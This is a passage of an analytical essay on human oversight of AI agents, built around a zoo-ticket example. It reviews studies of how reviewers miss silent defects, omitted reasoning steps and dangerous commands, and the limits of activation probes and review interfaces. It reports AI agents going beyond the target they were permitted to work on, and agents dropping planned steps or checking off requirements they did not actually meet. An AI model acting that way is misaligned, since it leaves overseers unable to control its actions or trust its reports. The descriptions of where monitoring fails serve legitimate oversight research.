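Suppose two agents recommend day tickets and give the parent the same two-line explanation, that three visits would cost $240 while the pass costs $260. The first agent opened the page of admission rules, considered both children's ages and wrote several hundred words of reasoning. The second wrote nothing before it answered.

The second agent's explanation is a summary written after the choice. A model produces its answer from left to right, so when the answer begins with "buy day tickets", the reasons come later. They may still be good. An experienced doctor may recognize a rash at a glance and only then list the signs that point to the diagnosis, and a colleague can still check those signs. But the list doesn't show what else the doctor considered, or whether the doctor had any doubt.

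A short explanation or chain of thought is no longer good evidence that a question was easy. The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI shows to developers, is also a poor measure of how much thinking an answer took, because a model that can solve a competition problem without writing out its reasoning may use very few tokens on a difficult choice. When an explanation is missing, the model may have had little to work out, it may have reasoned without writing, or the product may have left out the summary.

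Unwritten reasoning hinders some purposes of review more than others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes both mistakes and unauthorized actions among the things that overseers of an AI system may need to detect. An unauthorized purchase appears in the action trace even if the agent writes down none of its reasoning. But an assumption about who needs a ticket isn't an action, so the trace may contain no sign of it unless the agent writes it down.

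The parent can recover some of this by asking the agent to state its assumptions in the report. Even if the agent writes "I counted four paying visitors" only after reaching its answer, the parent can check that count against the zoo's rules and confirm from the total that the agent used it, since $100 a visit is the price for two adults and two paying children. This works for assumptions whose effects are visible in the result, but less well for a bias towards the option the user seems to favor, which may have no visible effect.

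OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives users a different reason to rely on the model. It calls Astra the company's most aligned model and tells users that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra never did. This substantial improvement in conduct may well matter more to most users than the loss of some readable reasoning. But the test measures how the model behaves in general, so it does little to help a reviewer check one doubtful recommendation.

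### Looking inside the model

If reasoning takes place in the activations, researchers can try to read those instead. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small program that tests for one chosen property. A researcher collects many examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activations each produces. From these examples, the probe learns a weight for each number in the activations. To check a new input, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and flags the input if the total is above a threshold.

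Probes take little compute to run, and developers have begun to use them in products. In 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs tended to fail on long ones, and the team needed new designs and more varied training examples to make them dependable. The work informed the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini. The result is encouraging, but agents produce long inputs, and specialists had already defined what these probes should look for and could find many examples of it.

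Non-specialists get very little direct use from tools that read a model's activations. Companies that host a model don't normally give customers its activations, and a non-specialist couldn't interpret the thousands of numbers anyway. For now, the most a user can expect is that the developer runs probes in the background and blocks or flags problems for them. OpenAI is still investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative to reading chains of thought.

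Probes also detect only what they were trained to detect. One trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks can't show the parent why the agent preferred the pass. A probe for assumptions that the user never stated would be more useful, but someone would first have to collect and label many examples. It would probably flag most tasks, since nearly every task involves some unstated assumption, and the parent would still have to work out that the assumption in this case concerned a two-year-old's ticket.

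## How well people find errors in an agent's work

A probe can't yet locate the mistake about the toddler's ticket, so the parent has to find it by reading the report or testing its conclusion. Two experiments have measured how often people find such mistakes. In one, programmers checked code that an agent had just written for them. In the other, crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, read short chains of reasoning and said whether each contained an error.

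### Six programming tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, a small piece of a program with a single job. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before handing in the code, they had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

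The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant got correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The order varied, and halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

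Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 percent.

In one task, the program had to calculate what each member owed by adding up approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too. If a member was charged $50 for a class and then refunded $50, the code gave a total of $50 instead of $0. Running the supplied example again might not show the fault. Testing a cancelled charge seems sensible but wouldn't show it either, because the code was right to ignore cancelled charges. To find the fault, a participant had to test a refund or read the code that handles refunds.

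This was the easiest of the six defects, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. The hardest, which only 1 of 12 fixed, was in a program for merging overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at 10:00 and another that began at 10:00. Catch rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and isn't a general rate at which people catch errors.

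### Where the checking broke down

The researchers also traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
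| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code beyond what the task required, but much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. For instance, they ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. When participants did produce evidence, they recognized the defect in 30 of 35 cases. These results support Jan Leike's narrower claim that confirming a possible bug is easier than finding one, and suggest that the hardest part of reviewing is thinking of what to test.

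### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 percent), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for caught ones. Confidence also hardly changed after participants saw their results from the first half. So a manager who asks a reviewer "are you sure?" will probably learn very little from the answer.

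People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of this difference is a result of finding the defect, because the longer time includes fixing it and testing the repair. The difference therefore does not show that another five minutes of checking would have caught many of the missed defects. Participants who caught a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent, against 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would catch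 a defect.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people already used agents made no detectable difference.

The rate also rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. People were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized more of the defects. Seeing their results probably taught them what kind of fault to expect, and one participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers in ordinary work rarely get feedback that quickly, and they aren't told that a third of their tasks contain a hidden fault.

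### After a visible failure

People fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one, although several participants said that an obvious failure made them more careful. After a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the defect was in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a task with correct code came in between.

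One possible explanation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success is enough to relax them again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled the rate. Fading alertness also can't explain the whole drop, because it should only have returned people to catching about 39 percent. A rate of 9 percent would mean that a failure followed by a success left them less careful than if they had never seen the failure. That is possible, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and mention the small number of people as a limitation.

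### Reading reasoning with a step missing

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied a simpler review task that required only reading. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, then a model's reasoning and verdict on whether someone's behavior was acceptable. The reasoning was originally sound, but for most readers the researchers had introduced one kind of error. An omission left out a premise or a step, a contradiction made the reasoning inconsistent, and an invention added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description.

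Readers first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
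| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row shows that some readers report errors that aren't there, so some of the correct reports in the other rows must be lucky guesses. If 15.5 percent of readers would have reported an error whatever they read, then about (39.4 − 15.5) ÷ (100 − 15.5) = 28 percent actually noticed the omission. The same correction gives 63 percent for contradictions and 60 percent for inventions.

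Omissions are probably harder to find because a reader has to know or guess what the missing step is, whereas they can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences. Some readers may also have noticed the gap and thought the missing step too obvious to mention. In the programming study, people most often failed because they didn't think to test the requirement that the code violated. The zoo report has the same kind of fault, since it leaves out that children under three get in free.

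Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that omissions were also the most common error, so readers may most often encounter the kind of error they are worst at noticing.

### Agreement, trust and a confident tone

Readers who agreed with the verdict tended to say they would trust the system, even when its reasoning was flawed. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Readers who agreed were also somewhat less likely to report an error.

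The study can't show that this is because people stop checking once they like the conclusion, though they might. Readers answered the question about errors first, and someone who has just reported an error will naturally give lower ratings afterwards. On a moral question, asking whether people trust a system's judgment is also close to asking whether they share its views. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement made readers less attentive. The results do show that missed errors had almost no effect on readers' opinions. Readers who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, nearly the same as the ratings from readers who saw sound reasoning.

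The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". Readers reported an error 50.4 percent of the time when the tone was hesitant, 47.0 percent when it was neutral and 40.5 percent when it was confident. They didn't say they trusted the system more when the tone was confident than when it was neutral. The error percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, because their average is close to the average of all four rows in the table and well below the average of the three rows for flawed reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest for omissions, so readers probably missed more real errors too.

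When Park and colleagues gave six models the same material, the models also caught fewer omissions (30 to 68 percent) than contradictions (70 to 94 percent). Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90 percent, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. A second model may therefore miss the same things the reviewer missed.

The subject and the readers limit how far these results apply. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, while someone checking a sum has a clearer standard to apply. Each crowd worker judged a single case with nothing at stake, and a parent about to spend $260 might read more carefully. The difference between kinds of error seems more likely to hold for other work than the exact percentages.

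### Why people check less over time

In both experiments, people knew they were supposed to evaluate something and did it only for a short time, while ordinary reviewers may do it every day for months.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is the classic account of what happens to people who supervise automated systems. An operator who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice and loses track of what is going on, yet still has to step in for the hardest cases, which become rarer as the machine improves.

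Two related habits make this worse. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. A reviewer with this bias may look at the work but still give the machine's answer too much weight. The analysts in the coin-flip trial may have shown it when they usually chose the agent's preferred option. The other habit is complacency, which means watching a system less closely, or not at all, because it has been reliable.

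Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, "I become mindless". Another had become careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Users have a reason to check more after an obvious failure like that, but not after a defect they don't notice, because the work seems to them like another success.

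### Approving commands one at a time

Asking permission before each action should, in principle, keep the user involved. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running a command or changing a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the same agent presents for approval. People seem much more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. Many have also found ways to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

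Anthropic tested the habit more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The company was promoting its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may do better than 13.6 percent on their own computers. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall during the session, because the stakes were equally low throughout. But some of the fall may reflect which testers reached the later requests, since those who approve without reading get to their fiftieth request sooner.

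In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for its individual and team plans. Many users therefore no longer approve each command, and Anthropic recommends manual approval only for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

An earlier study of the same product, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favorable picture of its users. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

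That interpretation is plausible, and watching may well be a better use of attention than clicking to approve each command. But interruptions would increase somewhat even without closer attention, because a new user can refuse a bad command, while a user who has turned off approvals can stop it only by interrupting. People also interrupt mostly for reasons that are easy to see, such as the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent of cases). They would have no such reason to interrupt an agent that counted a toddler as a paying visitor without saying so.

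The study also found that people were involved in 87 percent of the simplest actions agents took for Anthropic's business customers, but only 67 percent of the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which would mean that people check less often in the work that is hardest to check.

### More code to review

Software teams provide the best field data on review because they keep detailed records of who reviewed what. A programmer usually proposes a change to shared code in a "pull request", which someone else is supposed to review before the change becomes part of the program.

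*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on public projects over about seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9 percent of the requests in the first tenth of each person's reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

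Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were only adjusting to better code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But a comment usually points out a problem, so better code would also get fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't measure code quality. Pull requests also waited longer for review (13.5 hours, up from 3.9), which suggests reviewers had more to do but doesn't show how long they spent reading.

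Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human code. Both results could be true, because people may be reviewing more of the agents' code but less thoroughly.

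Agarwal and colleagues also found that defensible analytical choices could reverse their results. For example, agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The person who delegates a task is often the only one who reviews the work. That person knows best what they wanted, but may share the agent's assumptions because they wrote the instructions.

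The amount of work to review has grown as well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Faros AI sells software for measuring developers' productivity. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and the average request was 154 percent larger. Together those figures imply about five times as much changed code (1.98 × 2.54). Review time per request rose by 91 percent. If that is time spent reading, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line (1.91 ÷ 2.54 = 0.75). If it includes time spent waiting in a queue, the drop could be larger.

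AI-written code can also take more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee agents. The developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which lets through defects that the tests don't catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps.

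### Do agents erode the skills that review needs?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that a person who reviews agents' work for long enough becomes worse at reviewing it. Reviewing well takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the task itself. They warn of the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, and also that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill.

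Training could then make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Tired reviewers may approve a report because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, and training on those approvals would produce more such reports. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. They argue from earlier research and report no new experiments.

The most discussed evidence of skill loss among experts comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study compared the procedures they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction of an AI system that helps find growths that may become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before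 the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648). The review's search found no other direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians perform worse when they work without it.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The study was not a randomized trial, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths could be found. The number of growths found per procedure and the detection of advanced ones didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget much. They may instead have become used to relying on the AI and searched less carefully without it. That would still harm patients, but it is probably easier to get doctors to search carefully again than to restore a lost skill.

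Randomized experiments provide better evidence, but mostly about learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several. High-school students with unrestricted AI help did better on practice problems, but once the help was removed, they did worse than students who hadn't had it. A tutor designed to support learning avoided most of this harm. In other trials, brief AI help with mathematics or reading lowered people's persistence and performance immediately afterwards, and programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. Another study found no later loss of skill. The paper concludes that these results don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

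*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar short-term pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), people who used AI at work reported losing sharpness in planning and checking by hand, though self-reports can't show how much skill they lost. A physicist described a different problem, saying, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A reviewer in that position may see a possible error but lack the confidence to act on it.

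This evidence supports the claim about learners much better than the claim about experts. People who do a task with AI help often learn less about it, at least in the short term. It isn't yet clear that experienced people lose skills they already have, and none of these studies tested whether months of reviewing agents made people worse at finding agents' errors. That possibility is still worth taking seriously because skill at the task seems to help people find errors. In the programming experiment, people who knew more Python caught more defects, but people who used agents more often did not. If that is generally true, practice at delegating won't make up for lost practice at the task.

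Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize as they happen. The difference is real, but people also adapt by changing how they work. The users who moved from approving every command to interrupting the agent may be an example.

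### When checking less is reasonable

Reviewers may check less because they have learned that the agent is reliable or because the work is unimportant, so not all reduced checking is automation bias. Models have improved greatly, and checking every step of good work wastes time that could go to something riskier. The regular users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked more when the stakes were high, and some deliberately didn't check unimportant work. In the experiment, one participant explained that the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't deserve much effort.

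Reviewers usually judge an agent's reliability by the errors they have noticed. Suppose someone has reviewed 50 of an agent's tasks and found no errors. If they catch every error, they can be 95 percent confident that the agent makes errors in fewer than about 6 percent of such tasks. If they catch 39 percent of errors, as participants did with the silent defects, that limit rises to about 15 percent. They couldn't tell from how sure they felt what share of errors they were catching.

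People deciding whether to check an agent's work also find it hard to account for skill loss. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, while together they weaken the skill a person delegates. Practice is rarely the best use of a particular hour, so people who decide case by case may never practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers schedule regular work without AI.

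They also suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could use the results to estimate how many real errors get through, and then decide whether less checking is safe for that kind of work. For example, if a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40 percent, and also finds 8 real ones, the work probably contained about 20 real errors (8 ÷ 0.4), so about 12 got through.

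The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but the catch rates of 8 and 75 percent in the programming study show that this can be far from true. Someone also has to think of each error before planting it, so the test probably includes too few of the oversights that neither the agent nor the employer has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff instead of improving the reviews.

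## Interfaces designed for review

In the earlier worked example, evidence that made errors easier to see helped far more than extra reviewing time. Several research groups have tried to build interfaces that provide it. Some redesign the record of finished work. Others let the user edit the agent's plan, or make the user answer a question before approving the result.

### An aquarium with the zoo's problem

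Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, is an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and they must approve actions the agent can't undo. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch errors in this agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

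In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts at a task much like the zoo example. In that task, a family with two adults and children aged five and two wanted to know how much annual aquarium passes would save them over day tickets for four visits.

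Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

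Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only when something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Reading the record didn't always help. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the record when it listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

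Participants also had to decide what a correct answer would be. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. One of the three also accepted a list with only five of the six tuna recipes as "probably good enough".

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification display listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests, and the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could still open the full record.

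| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is uncertain because each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People using the specification also opened the full record eight times, compared with four for those using the flowchart, and this extra checking may explain part of the specification's advantage.

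When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. With the specification, some people instead saw the requirements but lost track of how the agent had reached its answer.

A full list of an agent's steps contains the details that reveal an error but is too long to read, while a short overview omits those details and can make a faulty run look reasonable. In the zoo example, the overview "find the prices, add them up, compare with the pass" looks equally sensible whether the agent counted three tickets or four.

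### Faster and more confident, with no more errors caught

The third study tested a design meant to ease this tension. It combined the specification with the full record, and reviewers could click on a requirement to see the text and screenshots behind it. An icon marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

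Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare an effect measured in seconds with one measured on a rating scale. For two separate groups of results, the formula is

g = (M₂ − M₁) ÷ s × (1 − 3 ÷ (4f − 1))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and f is the total number of results minus two. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to make effects look larger than they are. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

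For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence in their judgment was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. The combined standard deviation was about 1.34, and the published figures imply 11 missed errors with each display, so f is 20. The effect size is therefore (4.82 − 3.64) ÷ 1.34 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85, which is large and in the wrong direction, since people who were wrong were more confident with the new display.

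| Outcome | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, all three results are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

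The published percentages and averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came only from correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

The green check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own record, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent was wrong to report meeting it. People also tended to check parts where they could easily tell right from wrong, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The study may understate the benefit of the new interface, though, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves.

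### Showing finished work as a workflow

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *From Review to Reuse* with a display that resembles the flowchart. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished task into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and lines connect it to the operations that use its results. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

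Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only a chat window showing the request, a list of completed steps and the output. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 reviews with the graph (65 percent) and 7 of 23 without it (30 percent).

| Task | What went wrong | Correct with chat only | Correct with the workflow |
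|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | The request mixed up where relevant and irrelevant articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Cataloguing books | The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding customer reviews | The agent added old reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

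The graph helped most when an error changed the graph's shape. In the book task, one participant saw two branches where there should have been three. In the job task, the screening step looked normal in the graph, and the reviewer still had to question a place name in a CV. The zoo error would probably be hard to see in a graph too, because the step that adds up the tickets would look normal. Only someone who was already thinking of admission rules would notice that the graph had no step for looking them up.

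Several differences could explain why this graph did better than the flowchart. Its boxes contained the actual data, and some of the errors were of a kind that a graph shows well. The graph was also compared with a weaker baseline, because people in the chat condition had no full record of the agent's steps, while everyone in the Magentic-UI studies did.

How reviewers used the evidence also seems to have mattered. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the request, were right in 17 of 23 reviews, while those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10. Even with the chat window alone, people who compared sources were right in 6 of 10. This doesn't prove that comparing sources causes success, since careful people may do it more and also be better at spotting errors. But reviewers can compare sources without new software.

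Every task in the study contained an error, which is a serious limitation. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent, so the study doesn't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work. Wu and colleagues also refined their software on the same tasks they used in the study. They report times only for a follow-up task, so it is unclear how much longer people spent reviewing with the graph.

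### Finding the broken step in a chain of thought

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for reviewing the chain of thought itself. The tool splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier statements each one depends on. It then looks up factual claims on the web and translates the reasoning into formal logic, so a program can test whether each step follows from the ones before it. The user sees the steps as a row of circles. Suspected errors are red, and arcs connect them to the later steps they affect.

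One participant used it on a model's answer to a question about the 1977 baseball season. The model first gave a player's statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", then repeated them in later steps as established fact, although it had found no new evidence. A reader of a long text could easily have forgotten the original doubt by then.

The logic test is strict enough to flag a step that depends on an unstated assumption, so it should flag "four people, so $100 a visit", which follows only if everyone pays. But this strictness also produces many false alarms. In a test on 13 chains of thought, ReasonDiag found an average of 80 percent of the wrong sentences, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came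 from one mistaken flag early on, which led it to flag later steps as well.

It isn't known whether ReasonDiag makes people more accurate. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors the participants found. High ratings are weak evidence, because people in the third Magentic-UI study grew more confident without catching more errors. The tool also works best on raw chains of thought, which most users of the leading models can't see. It can process a reasoning summary, but in less detail.

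### Reviewing the plan before the work starts

An error in a plan takes less work to fix than one in finished work, and Claude Code users object to plans far more often than to single commands. The higher rate of objections doesn't show whether their changes make the plans better.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of letting people edit an agent's plan. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and only some could edit the plans. One plan was faulty because it put two actions into a single step, so the agent missed a transaction. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But on the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing made it worse on average. On one of these, the success rate was 89 to 95 percent without editing and 75 to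 82 percent with it.

Editing also took more effort and left people less confident in the plans, but it didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. Most people trusted the flawed plans. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Correcting the agent while it worked was sometimes more useful than reviewing its plan. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions succeeded 22 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for those who couldn't. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this error because the agent made it while carrying out the plan.

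The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026. Better models should write fewer faulty plans, so there would be fewer plans for people to improve and more that their edits could make worse.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is a document editor for scientists that lets users revise an agent's plan throughout the work. The agent proposes the plan, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The user can run one step, correct its result (for instance, by removing irrelevant papers from a list), and then change the rest of the plan.

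In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat interface. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about as easy to use. With Cocoa, they spent 34 percent of the session passively inspecting output, compared with 54 percent with the chat interface, and edited 28 of the 86 plan steps. Some checked the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, so that a bad list wouldn't affect later steps. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, particularly those that involved strategy or new ideas.

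This is close to the partnership Licklider wanted, in which the user corrects the thinking as it happens, and it requires the same continuous attention. The results cover control and ease of use, not whether people caught more errors. People may have spent less time inspecting output because they had already dealt with the problems, or because they looked less carefully.

### Making the reviewer think first

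A reviewer who reads the agent's answer first may never form an independent view. Pilots and doctors use checklists to deal with similar problems, and doctors may also have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. A simple version for AI requires reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's.

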